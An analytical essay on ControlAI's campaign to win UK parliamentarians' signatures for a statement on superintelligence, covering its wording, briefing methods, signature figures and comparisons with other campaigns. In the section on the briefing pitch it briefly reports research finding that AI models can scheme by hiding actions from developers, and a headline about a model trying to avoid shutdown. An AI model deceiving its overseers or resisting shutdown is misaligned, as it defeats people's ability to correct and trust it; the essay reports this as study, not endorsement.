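# ControlAI's campaign to sign up UK parliamentarians against superintelligence

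## Who ControlAI is and what its statement asks for

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks. Since late 2024, its staff have met members of the UK's parliaments individually, told them why leading AI scientists fear that such systems could cause human extinction, and asked them to support a three-paragraph statement. ControlAI counted more than 100 signatories in December 2025 and 125 by May 2026. The signatories call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems, which is much weaker than a prohibition, and much of the argument about the campaign is about this difference.

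Andrea Miotti, the chief executive, founded ControlAI in October 2023. According to its *About Us* page, it operates in the UK as a private company limited by guarantee, a usual form for non-profits, and in the US as a 501(c)(4), a type of non-profit that American law allows to lobby. Its known funders include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Gabriel Alfour is an adviser to ControlAI and co-founded the AI safety start-up Conjecture, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (2026), he recalls that ControlAI began with short campaigns on several subjects to start bringing in funding, and only afterwards raised money for sustained work on superintelligence.

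ControlAI ran the first of those short campaigns around the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It opposed "Responsible Scaling Policies", the rules that AI companies write for themselves about which safeguards a more powerful model needs. ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* argues that these policies would let companies scale without limits, and credits the organisation with keeping them out of the summit's communiqué. ControlAI also campaigned against exempting foundation models, the large general models on which other products run, from the EU's AI Act. Its *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* lists the defeat of that exemption as an achievement. Many other groups and governments were also trying to influence both decisions, so it is hard to establish how much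 ControlAI contributed to either outcome.

From December 2023 to June 2024, ControlAI campaigned for a ban on deepfakes, AI-generated voices, images and videos that pass for a real person without that person's consent. By ControlAI's count in *Campaign against Deepfakes*, 64 UK legislators endorsed the proposal. Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians, writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that the organisation had no insider contacts in Parliament when it began its superintelligence campaign. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, lgonza writes that it started with no contacts at all. García Martínez's account is believable, but lgonza's is not, because ControlAI had collected the 64 endorsements only months before.

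### The Direct Institutional Plan

Once it had money to work on superintelligence, ControlAI tried what Alfour calls the traditional methods of policy work, but could not tell whether they made any difference. He then devised the Direct Institutional Plan, which the organisation now follows. He believed that most politicians had never heard of superintelligence or the extinction risk that some experts see in it. He thought other policy groups acted as though politicians already knew about the risk and needed careful persuading, and so kept to milder subjects.

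ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* sets out two steps. The first is to draft policies aimed at superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and try to convince each to take a stance on those policies. ControlAI had already drafted its own policies, which would ban the deliberate development of superintelligence and forbid certain dangerous capabilities, such as hacking and automated AI research. Before running a system, developers would have to show that it will not use a forbidden capability, and they would need a licence for advanced development. The UK campaign began as a pilot a few months before ControlAI publicly launched the plan in March 2025.

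*Designing the DIP* explains ControlAI's reasoning behind its Direct Institutional Plan. The organisation criticises evaluation groups such as METR, which test AI models for dangerous behaviour, for only passing warnings to companies or governments and hoping that somebody acts. It criticises the funder Open Philanthropy for placing trusted people in influential posts instead of informing the public. It also accuses many people who worry about extinction of discussing it among themselves for a decade while playing it down to governments. The plan is meant to be open about its goal, which is national laws banning superintelligence and an international agreement to enforce them.

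### Parliament and Labour's promise

The UK Parliament at Westminster has two chambers. Voters elect the 650 MPs of the House of Commons. Members of the House of Lords, known as peers, are not elected, and they can revise and delay bills but seldom stop them. Ministers control most of the Commons' time, so a bill without government support rarely becomes law. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own legislatures (the Scottish Parliament, the Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly) with powers over areas such as health and education, but none can pass UK-wide law. ControlAI also sought signatures from their members, who by signing are in effect urging Westminster to act.

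The campaign could ask Westminster for something Labour had already promised. Computer Weekly reported that Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King read out the new government's legislative programme on 17 July, saying that ministers would seek legislation to "place requirements on those working to develop the most powerful artificial intelligence models" (Euronews, 2024). Many had expected an AI bill that day, but the government did not announce one.

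Nobody outside government could tell what the requirements would be. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, found nothing about their content in the speech or the accompanying briefing notes. The best clue came from Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election. He had said in February 2024 that Labour would legally require AI companies to share their test results. In opposition he had also talked of making companies report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, and of safety testing under independent oversight. These duties would apply to companies as they continued to build AI, which Kyle was not proposing to stop.

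### The wording

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens by saying that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should ...". The quotation comes from a one-sentence declaration that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in 2023. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research, as well as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hinton and Hassabis won their Nobel Prizes in 2024. ControlAI left out the end of the original sentence, which ranks the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

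A signatory to this paragraph asserts that certain people said something, which is true and easy to check. The signatory need not say whether AI could cause extinction, or how likely or how soon that is. The appeal to authority is deliberate. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, explains that if she tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, the burden of proof falls on her, and she lacks the standing to meet it. If she instead shows the list of people who signed in 2023, the question becomes why they are worried.

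ControlAI tends to describe the result more strongly than the text allows. In *The Direct Institutional Plan* it writes of lawmakers "recognizing extinction risks from AI", but the lawmakers had signed a statement that others recognise those risks. García Martínez is closer to the text when she writes that supporters "acknowledged the concern". Reporting other people's views in this way can also mislead outsiders. Friedman (2025), in *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*, first reported that Hinton and Bengio backed ControlAI's campaign. The article was later corrected to say that they had signed the 2023 declaration.

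ControlAI nearly dropped the word "extinction" from its statement. García Martínez recalls that when ControlAI showed a draft to a number of MPs and parliamentary staffers, they all told her, "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." She found this discouraging and at times believed them. ControlAI kept the word because the experts had used it and she did not want to soften their message. Her rule was also to change peripheral things on slight evidence but core messages only on a great deal of it, and she had only a few early conversations to go on. Parliamentarians did sign, but the text never required them to assert the risk in their own voice, so the MPs and staffers may still have been right that many would hesitate to do that.

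The second paragraph divides AI in two. Specialised systems, such as those that advance science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", while superintelligent ones "would compromise national and global security". Here the signatory makes a strong claim, because the statement says "would" rather than "could". But the statement does not define superintelligence, and ControlAI has defined it in more than one way elsewhere. *The Direct Institutional Plan* defines it as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Miotti described it to Friedman as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security", escape human oversight and upend international stability. On Miotti's description, the claim about security is true by definition, because a system that could not compromise security would not count as superintelligent. On the plan's definition, it is a prediction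 about what very great intelligence would do, which people can reasonably dispute.

The paragraph also leaves out the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots and coding agents, which are neither specialised nor more intelligent than all of humanity combined. By signing, a parliamentarian takes no position on whether these models are good or bad for the country.

In the third paragraph of its statement, ControlAI asks the UK to secure the benefits and reduce the risks of AI by "delivering on its promise" to bring in "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Binding regulation means legal duties, as opposed to the voluntary commitments that companies had made until then. The statement sets no threshold for "most powerful", so a law covering three companies or thirty could satisfy it. It also names no regulator or penalty and contains no ban. Asking the government to keep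 its own promise made signing easy for Labour members, who could present it as loyalty to the manifesto, and for opposition members, who could present it as holding ministers to account.

### Regulation or prohibition

An MP who opposes a ban on superintelligence could sign the statement in good faith. She might want the state to license large AI developers and test their models, but would vote against a ban because she thinks the research would simply move abroad. She could accept the report of what experts said, and the demand for binding regulation is her own policy and close to what Kyle had described. Only the sentence on security needs thought, and she can accept that superintelligence would be dangerous while doubting that a British ban would prevent it. A colleague who expects superintelligence to be safe and beneficial could not sign in good faith, at least if he reads the second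 paragraph carefully.

Readers have interpreted what the statement leaves unspecified in different ways. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer and a signatory, told the Lords in January 2026 that the campaign's proposals include banning deliberate superintelligence development (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). ControlAI's policy papers do propose this ban, but it is not in the statement he signed. One supporter, writing in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), quoted the third paragraph and named the government's AI Security Institute as the regulator, though the statement doesn't name one. Fortune (2026) treated the second paragraph as the main point and described a campaign for official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat.

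A commenter on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* criticised this looseness, dividing political acts into fake and real and counting "signing a vague statement" as fake. The commenter argued that lawmakers must accept the underlying view of the world to pass a law that stops companies from making a lot of money, and that a signature does not show that they accept it. Alfour replied that he wants a sequence of public political acts, each harder and more important than the last. He asked what "real" meant beyond something that nobody has done yet.

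In her fuller defence of the statement, García Martínez writes that its purpose was to raise awareness, build a coalition and create "common knowledge", a state in which lawmakers understand the problem and can see that their colleagues do too. Public signatures help with this because others can check them. Once parliamentarians understood the issue, ControlAI could turn the conversation to prohibition. This order makes sense, because people have little basis for endorsing a treaty against superintelligence 45 minutes after learning what it is. By her earlier estimate, 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of tools like ChatGPT. Some did move on, and she reports MPs calling for a prohibition in debates and articles by December 2025. She also acknowledges that deepfake scandals and the visible pace of AI helped.

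ControlAI was also open about its larger aim. Its website calls for a prohibition and, beside the statement, advertises a draft AI bill that it had presented to the prime minister's office. The UK statement is still vague. Under the Direct Institutional Plan, campaigners are meant to seek a stance on specific policies, but the statement contains hardly any. In the German version of its *Campaign Statement*, ControlAI asks outright for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, so it evidently does not consider the milder wording necessary everywhere. The stronger request came to the UK in 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and signatory, introduced a bill against superintelligence that ControlAI had drafted, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. The list of signatories to the earlier statement does not show how many of them would vote for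 the bill.

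## How briefings and constituents' emails won signatures, in the UK and abroad

ControlAI emailed parliamentarians it did not know to ask for a meeting, and at the meeting asked for a signature. lgonza lists the steps as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. About three full-time staff did this work in the UK. García Martínez, who led it, has described the briefings in the most detail. Many of the figures come from lgonza and a co-author. Both of these writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They declare this as a conflict of interest.

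### From cold email to signature

A typical MP employs three to five people, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and none is free to study AI. Peers have even fewer staff, and some have none. García Martínez began by looking for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow and reached few people. She then wrote to others cold, and more agreed to meet than she had expected. She thinks they accepted because their own offices could not give them 45 minutes of explanation.

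An MP may well ignore the first two emails. García Martínez kept writing because a reply often depends on which message is at the top of the inbox when the MP has a free moment. She reports that nobody got angry and some people thanked her. Before a meeting, she checked Hansard, the official record of debates, for what the parliamentarian had said about AI.

Two ControlAI staff usually attended the briefings. Between September 2024 and February 2026, García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to their staff alone. By her breakdown, 42 per cent of the sample were MPs, 35 per cent were peers and 22 per cent sat in the devolved legislatures. The meetings with parliamentarians' staff were useful for testing new arguments, because the staff asked more questions and said plainly what they had not understood. She kept about 80 per cent of the pitch fixed and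 experimented with the rest.

García Martínez then asks the MP to sign. The MP only has to send a short email, and ControlAI adds the MP's name and photograph to its public list. García Martínez treats the answer as the best measure of how a meeting went, because parliamentarians are too polite to say that it wasted their time. She also asks whether a colleague might be interested, and for an introduction if that colleague is hard to reach. Once a few dozen parliamentarians had signed, they began making introductions on their own initiative.

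One parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through a meeting and said, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." An MP can press for a better bus service in her constituency, but she cannot do much about superintelligence alone. Because of this complaint, García Martínez now mentions possible next steps early in the conversation, such as sponsoring an event in Parliament, speaking in a debate or backing an amendment. Most signatories have not gone that far in public. By lgonza's count, the briefings led to 20 public statements about extinction risk, compared with 125 signatures.

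### The pitch

García Martínez, an economist by training, opens her briefings with the list of experts who signed the 2023 declaration on extinction. Parliamentarians read through it, sometimes remarking that even Bill Gates signed. Some are uneasy that people building AI signed it too. She tells them that she felt the same and wanted to know what worried those developers, which leads her to discuss the technology itself.

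Her main point here is that AI is "grown, not built", a phrase she takes from *The Compendium*, a 2024 text Alfour co-wrote. Engineers write ordinary software line by line and know broadly how it works. To make a modern AI system, they instead feed large amounts of data to a neural network, a kind of program loosely inspired by the brain, which learns from patterns in the data. They can learn little by looking inside the finished network. She quotes Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessing that people understand "maybe" 3 per cent of how these systems work. Many parliamentarians had assumed that an AI system would deceive its users only if an engineer had programmed it to, and they were very surprised to learn otherwise.

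The slogan is accurate and easy to repeat, which matters to a politician who will have to explain her signature to others. But the fact that nobody understands AI is not enough to show that it may kill everyone. Doctors could safely prescribe aspirin for some seventy years before anybody worked out how it acts because they had watched what it did to patients. García Martínez also needs evidence that AI systems can act against the people who run them.

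She supports this with a December 2024 paper by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The researchers found that several leading models could scheme, meaning they would hide their actions from their developers to reach a goal. García Martínez often refers to a Times report headlined "'Scheming' ChatGPT tried to stop itself from being shut down". The headline leaves out that the researchers had told the models to pursue a goal and had put them in situations where deceit would help. The paper supports her point that such behaviour is possible, but an MP who saw only the headline could think a chatbot had done this in ordinary use.

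García Martínez then compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load. Drug companies must complete trials in several phases before selling a medicine, and regulators certify an aircraft before it takes passengers. If AI is comparably risky, its developers should also have to demonstrate safety first. She notes that a critic has to argue either that those industries are overregulated or that AI is unlike them.

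The second reply is more serious. Engineers know how to test a bridge, but no accepted test would show that a superintelligent system is safe. A law requiring such proof would therefore prohibit superintelligence until someone found a test. David Krueger, a machine learning professor whose endorsement ControlAI prints beside its Canadian statement, argues that AI companies cannot currently meet any effective rules because they don't understand their own systems. So an MP who fully accepts the bridge comparison has moved closer to ControlAI's goal than the statement asks her to.

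When a reader of the first account asked what ControlAI was proposing, García Martínez described a regulator that would license the training of any model that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Large data centres and some applications built on licensed models would also need licences. The regulator could prohibit the development of superintelligence.

To show that voters care, ControlAI commissioned polling from YouGov, which found that 79 per cent of the British public supported creating an AI regulator and 87 per cent supported making developers prove that their systems are safe before release. These results support the statement's request for binding regulation, but they don't show how much AI matters to people compared with the health service or their rent, which an MP choosing between causes also needs to know. García Martínez says that some politicians care about polls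 more than others. Nearly all the parliamentarians liked press cuttings, and they would usually ask to keep them as soon as she took them out.

Labour and Conservative meetings mostly felt the same to her, though she had expected them to differ. Party mattered less than a parliamentarian's own history, such as a background in computing, earlier work on the environment or a child working in technology.

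### Objections

Some parliamentarians suspect that the heads of AI companies exaggerate the danger to attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but answers that scientists such as Bengio have given the same warning, and that Hinton left Google to speak freely. Employees have also risked millions of dollars in shares to criticise their companies, and several members of OpenAI's safety teams have resigned. The executives may well have mixed motives, but this is a good answer because those motives don't explain why scientists are also on the 2023 list.

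Others had tried AI and found it unimpressive. One staff member told García Martínez that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" She had no quick reply, and jokes that a robot doing a backflip would persuade people better than any pitch. Concrete examples of worrying AI behaviour helped a little.

A more pessimistic group asked how a state that could not get videos of suicides off the internet would manage something as powerful as AI. García Martínez responds that this is a reason to act early, because nobody can uninvent a technology once it is out. That addresses timing but not the sceptics' doubt about competence, since a government that failed to regulate social media might fail just as badly at regulating AI in advance.

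One parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. García Martínez suggests asking whether boards always prevent harm, and most people quickly see that they do not. She also explains that an AI system can scheme without being conscious or evil. It only has to work out that doing what its developer wants is not the best way to reach its own goal.

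Readers who commented on the first account objected to the method. One was surprised that it did not mention China, since politicians will ask whether slowing down means losing a race. García Martínez replied that China does come up in meetings, and that racing to build something nobody understands is neither desirable nor inevitable. She did not say what an MP should do if China carries on. Another reader found the results alarming, arguing that if ControlAI could move officials so easily with fear, lobbyists with something to offer should be able to move them further. A third answered that this would be true only if politicians followed whoever reached them first.

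The second reader has a point, because many parliamentarians signed soon after first hearing about the subject and had heard mostly one side. But several MPs told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits. lgonza counts at least 530 meetings between ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

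### How often a briefing led to a signature

García Martínez reports that by May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians she had met supported the campaign. Miotti (2026) puts the rate at about one in two for the period up to January 2026, and lgonza gives 48.5 per cent as of May 2026. The briefings may have become much more persuasive, but these figures do not measure quite the same thing.

lgonza's rate leaves out parliamentarians who already supported the campaign when the meeting began, including any who signed in the room before it started. It also leaves out those who signed by email and never had a meeting. García Martínez simply gives the share of people she met who went on to support the campaign. Timing matters too. An MP who had a briefing in early May 2025 and signed in July would count as a failure in the first figure and a success in the later ones.

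The later rate of 48.5 per cent also appears to include the early meetings. About a third of the first 70 parliamentarians signed, or roughly 23. At 48.5 per cent, the 160 or so meetings held by May 2026 would have produced about 78 signatures. The 90 later meetings would account for the other 55, a success rate of around 60 per cent. Some of those 55 were probably slow signers from the first group. Introductions must have helped too, since a signatory's colleague is easier to persuade than a stranger.

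The same arithmetic suggests that many signatures did not come from briefings. If meetings produced 78 of the 125 signatures, 47 came some other way. The true number may be higher, because not every meeting was a first briefing. In García Martínez's count to February 2026, 126 of just over 150 meetings were introductory briefings with a parliamentarian. If the same share holds for lgonza's 160 meetings, about 134 were introductory briefings. Those would have produced 65 signatures, and the other 60 would have come some other way.

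So perhaps 45 to 60 parliamentarians, more than a third of the total, signed without a briefing changing their position. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to constituents' emails alone. The rest presumably signed because a colleague recommended it or ControlAI's staff asked them in writing, but the published figures do not separate these routes. Another organisation copying the method would be wrong to assume that briefings won all the signatures. These 45 to 60 signatures are also weaker evidence that the signatories understood the issue, which the briefings were meant to explain.

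Both rates cover only people who agreed to meet. Miotti writes that ControlAI began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, and 160 meetings would reach only about a tenth of them. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to discuss human extinction are probably more open to the argument than those who don't, so ControlAI could not expect half of the remaining nine-tenths to sign.

### Emails from constituents

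ControlAI also gives members of the public a tool for sending their representatives a message that ControlAI has written. ControlAI says this takes a minute or two, while the web guide *Make your voice heard on AI Safety* gives three minutes. According to ControlAI's description of the tool, constituents use it to tell their MP that they are worried about superintelligence and want legislation to prohibit its development. This is more than ControlAI's staff ask for when they request a signature.

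ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in the UK. By May 2026 the UK subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, and lgonza estimates that these alone won 5 to 10 signatures. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, whereas about half of briefings won one. But emails cost ControlAI very little once the emailing tool exists, so a low rate may still be worthwhile. The emailing grew mainly in the second half of 2025, too late to explain the early signatures.

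García Martínez gives the emails a bigger role. She writes that as more constituents used the tool, the problem became more salient to MPs, who also saw colleagues they trusted getting involved. Both accounts can be right, because lgonza's estimate includes only signatures won by emails alone. If an MP accepted a meeting because of constituents' emails and signed at the end of it, her signature would count as a success for the briefing. ControlAI could test whether emails lead to meetings by checking whether MPs who received many emails accepted meetings more often than those who received few. Constituents' emails could directly influence only MPs and members of the devolved legislatures, since peers have no constituents.

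A reader who commented in 2025 urged ControlAI to put more effort into the public, arguing that politicians with so little time could hardly justify spending it on a subject their constituents were not raising. The emails partly address that criticism, but most of the messages that ControlAI's tools generate go to American politicians. Miotti counts more than 160,000 messages from over 30,000 people in the UK and US combined.

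### Canada, the United States and Germany

ControlAI held its first Canadian meeting in July 2025 and has relied on one person there, Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher who previously worked with Bengio at Mila, the Quebec AI institute. ControlAI says he briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026 alone. Writing as Ishual (2026) in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, he reports having briefed over 135 lawmakers by November 2026, nearly a third of the Canadian Parliament, including more than 100 MPs.

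lgonza treats the early Canadian results as some evidence that the method works outside the UK, while admitting that the figures cannot separate a good plan from good people carrying it out. Buteau is a case in point. García Martínez borrows her authority from a list of famous scientists, and Buteau had worked for one of the scientists on it.

The Canadian statement became public in June 2026. It defines superintelligent AI, unlike the British one, and asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit its development. An MP who supports licensing AI companies and opposes a ban could sign the British statement but not the Canadian one. ControlAI's home page gave the number of Canadian supporters as more than 30 in August 2026, and Ishual put it above 40 by November.

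One version of the list that ControlAI published has only 13 entries, and in one of them Martin Champoux signs on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs candidates only in Quebec. If the total counts each of those MPs, a single party's decision may account for around half of it. The other entries include Liberals, Conservatives and senators, so the request for a ban attracted support across parties. ControlAI might have been able to ask for a ban in the UK too, though British MPs in late 2024 had no earlier coalition abroad to reassure them.

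Miotti also credits ControlAI's work with prompting a series of hearings on AI risk in the Canadian Parliament. ControlAI has testified before two Senate and two House of Commons committees there. Connor Leahy, its US director, spoke by video to the Senate's transport and communications committee on 15 April 2026 (Senate of Canada, 2026). Other witnesses included Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, both of which have long warned about extinction. At one hearing, a witness urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk and begin negotiating an international prohibition (transcript on openparliament.ca).

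In the US, ControlAI says that it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff" since mid-2025. Most of these were staff. lgonza reports that in roughly the first nine months, with little more than one full-time person on the work, ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff at more than 90 offices. ControlAI also counts over 195,000 messages from American constituents to elected officials. It asks Congress for a global prohibition on superintelligence, but declines to support a moratorium on data centres because it says this would not deal with the extinction risk. Its home page gives totals for British and Canadian supporters but not American ones.

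ControlAI also had one member of staff in Germany, and by April 2026 its German page listed one supporter, Matthias David Mieves. ControlAI had hastily adapted the German statement from the Canadian one. The statement called protecting Germans from superintelligence a national security priority but still asked Canada to negotiate the ban.

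## Who signed, how the number grew and how the press covered it

### From 16 signatories to 125

The campaign's first public figure was 16 signatories. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported it in TIME on 6 February 2025 and said the signatories came from both major parties. ControlAI gave no total for mid-2025, but García Martínez's success rate suggests around 25 by mid-May. The total passed 100 in the second week of December. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Miotti, 2026) gives more than 110 for the period up to January 2026, and lgonza gives 125 on 5 May. The latest figure, from ControlAI's home page in August 2026, is "over 125".

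ControlAI has given three different dates for the campaign's start. García Martínez writes in one article both that it began asking for support in September 2024 and that it began briefing parliamentarians "systematically" in November. ControlAI's page on its UK work also gives November, while Miotti counts results from December. The earliest meetings may have been trials, which would explain the difference. The choice of date affects lgonza's comparison of ControlAI's speed with that of other campaigns.

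García Martínez describes three phases of growth. The first signatures were the hardest to get, because early supporters had no colleagues alongside them and saw more risk in taking a stance. The number then rose steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50 as ControlAI gave more briefings. After that, signatories introduced their colleagues, meetings became easier to arrange, and each new signature took less work. In 2026, she wrote that the message was "spreading faster and faster".

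The published totals fit García Martínez's account until December 2025. ControlAI gained two or three signatories a month between February and mid-May, and then about 11 a month until it passed 100. It added only about 25 more between early December and early May, or about five a month, and the total hardly moved from May to August. García Martínez was writing about debates and press coverage as well as signatures, so she may be right about the message, but the number of signatories was no longer accelerating when she wrote. ControlAI may already have reached most of the parliamentarians who were easy to persuade, and by then it was also spending time on legislation. Members of the Scottish and Welsh legislatures also had elections in May.

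### Who is on the list

lgonza divides the 125 into 93 at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The list that ControlAI had on its website on 16 May 2026 contains 120 different names, with one Labour MP, Kim Johnson, appearing twice. It has 44 MPs, 44 peers and all 32 devolved members, so the five missing people must be MPs or peers. ControlAI may simply have been slow to update the page.

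The list does not give parties, but these are public knowledge. By party, the 120 divide as follows:

| Party or group | MPs | Peers | Devolved members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 25 | 8 | 6 | 39 |
| Conservative | 3 | 17 | 2 | 22 |
| Scottish National Party (SNP) | 5 | 0 | 9 | 14 |
| Greens | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Plaid Cymru (Wales) | 4 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Liberal Democrats | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
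| SDLP (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Alliance (Northern Ireland) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Independent "crossbench" peers and bishops | 0 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| Others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 44 | 44 | 32 | 120 |

The four peers under "Others" sit outside the party groups or have done so in recent years.

About 7 per cent of MPs have signed, as have nearly 6 per cent of the House of Lords, which has roughly 800 members. The share was highest in the devolved legislatures, which have the least power over AI law. They had 279 seats between them before the May elections, and more than one in ten of their members signed.

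The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but support varies widely between parties. Conservatives are the largest group among the peers who signed, but only 3 of the 121 Conservative MPs elected in 2024 signed, and only one of the 72 Liberal Democrats. All four Green MPs and all four Plaid Cymru MPs elected that year signed, as did five of the nine from the SNP. Nobody from Reform UK or Sinn Féin is on the list. No sitting Democratic Unionist MP or Assembly member is on it either, although the party's former leader, Baroness Foster, signed as a peer.

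The 25 Labour MPs who signed matter most to a Labour government, and they make up about 6 per cent of the Labour MPs elected in 2024. Several are on the left of the party and often disagree with its leaders. After the election, Labour temporarily suspended at least four of them from its parliamentary party for voting against the government: John McDonnell, Rachael Maskell, Brian Leishman and Neil Duncan-Jordan. MPs like these risk little by putting pressure on ministers, and ministers are used to ignoring them. Support from a large group of MPs who normally vote with the government would have meant more.

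The list is stronger on former ministers. Lord Browne was defence secretary, Sir John Whittingdale was culture secretary and Baroness Evans led the House of Lords. Anneliese Dodds was a minister under Keir Starmer until February 2025. Viscount Camrose may be the most useful name to ControlAI, because he was the minister for AI in the last Conservative government, which decided against new AI legislation. Lord Butler, a crossbencher, was head of the civil service under three prime ministers. The bishops of Oxford and Hereford also signed, as did Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's rights online.

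No UK government minister was on the list in May 2026. This is unsurprising, because signing would have meant publicly telling their own government to keep its promise. Northern Ireland's justice minister, Naomi Long, did sign, but her government isn't responsible for AI regulation.

Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count. ControlAI's list of 16 May still included all 16 Scottish and all nine Welsh members who had signed. All 25 are very unlikely to have stood again and won, and the total in August was no lower. ControlAI therefore seems to count everyone who held office when they signed, including people who have since left. This is a reasonable record of who has supported the statement, but the total can only go up, and it will overstate current support more with every election.

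### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI's 125 signatories with the results of eight other British campaigns. As well as belonging to a group that some of ControlAI's staff founded, they took their figures for ControlAI from its impact report, its website and its staff, and they conclude that donors should give it more money. They ask for criticism of their method.

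Three of the eight campaigns are similar enough for a useful comparison. Since 2020, Zero Hour, a small organisation, has asked parliamentarians to back its Climate and Nature Bill. The People's Pledge began in 2011 and asked MPs to support a referendum on EU membership. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, launched The Big Ask in 2005 to demand a law to cut carbon emissions. MPs supported the campaign by signing an early day motion, which lets them show support for a cause but almost never leads to a debate. The other five are harder to compare because, for instance, one counted local councillors and another counted pledges from voters.

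| Campaign | Supporters | Period | Supporters per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 47 MPs | 16 months | 94 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 87 |
| Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |

Measured by supporters per year, as lgonza does, ControlAI grew twice as fast as Zero Hour and slightly faster than the People's Pledge. But ControlAI's total includes 32 members of devolved legislatures, and the other three campaigns' totals include none. Without them, ControlAI gained about 70 supporters a year. Among MPs alone, it was no faster than Zero Hour and less than half as fast as the People's Pledge. Zero Hour's average covers a much longer period, so Zero Hour may have grown faster than ControlAI at the same age. The Big Ask was certainly faster than its calculated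 average, because an early day motion lapses at the end of each parliamentary session and Friends of the Earth must have collected the 412 signatures in well under 3.5 years.

Counting only 16 months also makes the campaign look faster than it may have been. If it started in September 2024, when García Martínez says she began asking for support, it took 20 months and gained 75 supporters a year, fewer than the People's Pledge. lgonza's estimate that 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians have signed looks too high, because it implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the Commons and Lords without the devolved legislatures. If those are included, the share is about 7 per cent.

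lgonza calculates that each of ControlAI's three or so parliamentary staff won about 31 supporters a year, more than in the campaigns that relied on the public. That is impressive next to the Big Ask, which had 10 to 20 people doing this work. Zero Hour is a different matter. lgonza estimates that it had one or two, which means between 22 and 45 supporters each, so it may have been more efficient than ControlAI.

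The two campaigns also asked parliamentarians to agree to different things. lgonza rates ControlAI's request as a "high" level of commitment and the People's Pledge's as "moderate", which seems the wrong way round. ControlAI's signatories asked the government to keep a promise, without naming a specific measure. Supporters of a referendum were opposing their own leaders, and 81 Conservative MPs defied party orders to vote for one in October 2011. In early 2025, though, an MP who signed a text about human extinction may have worried about looking foolish, a risk that supporters of a referendum didn't face.

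lgonza also argues that ControlAI had none of the advantages that helped the others, such as insiders among its founders, famous early supporters or existing public support. Two of these claims are doubtful. ControlAI already had contacts from its deepfakes campaign. And lgonza credits the People's Pledge with existing public support because a YouGov poll had found 61 per cent of the public in favour of a referendum, while YouGov found in January 2025 that 60 per cent of the British public would outlaw AI that is smarter than humans. Europe was a much more familiar subject, and people felt more strongly about it, so ControlAI's position was still weaker. But public opinion was already on its side.

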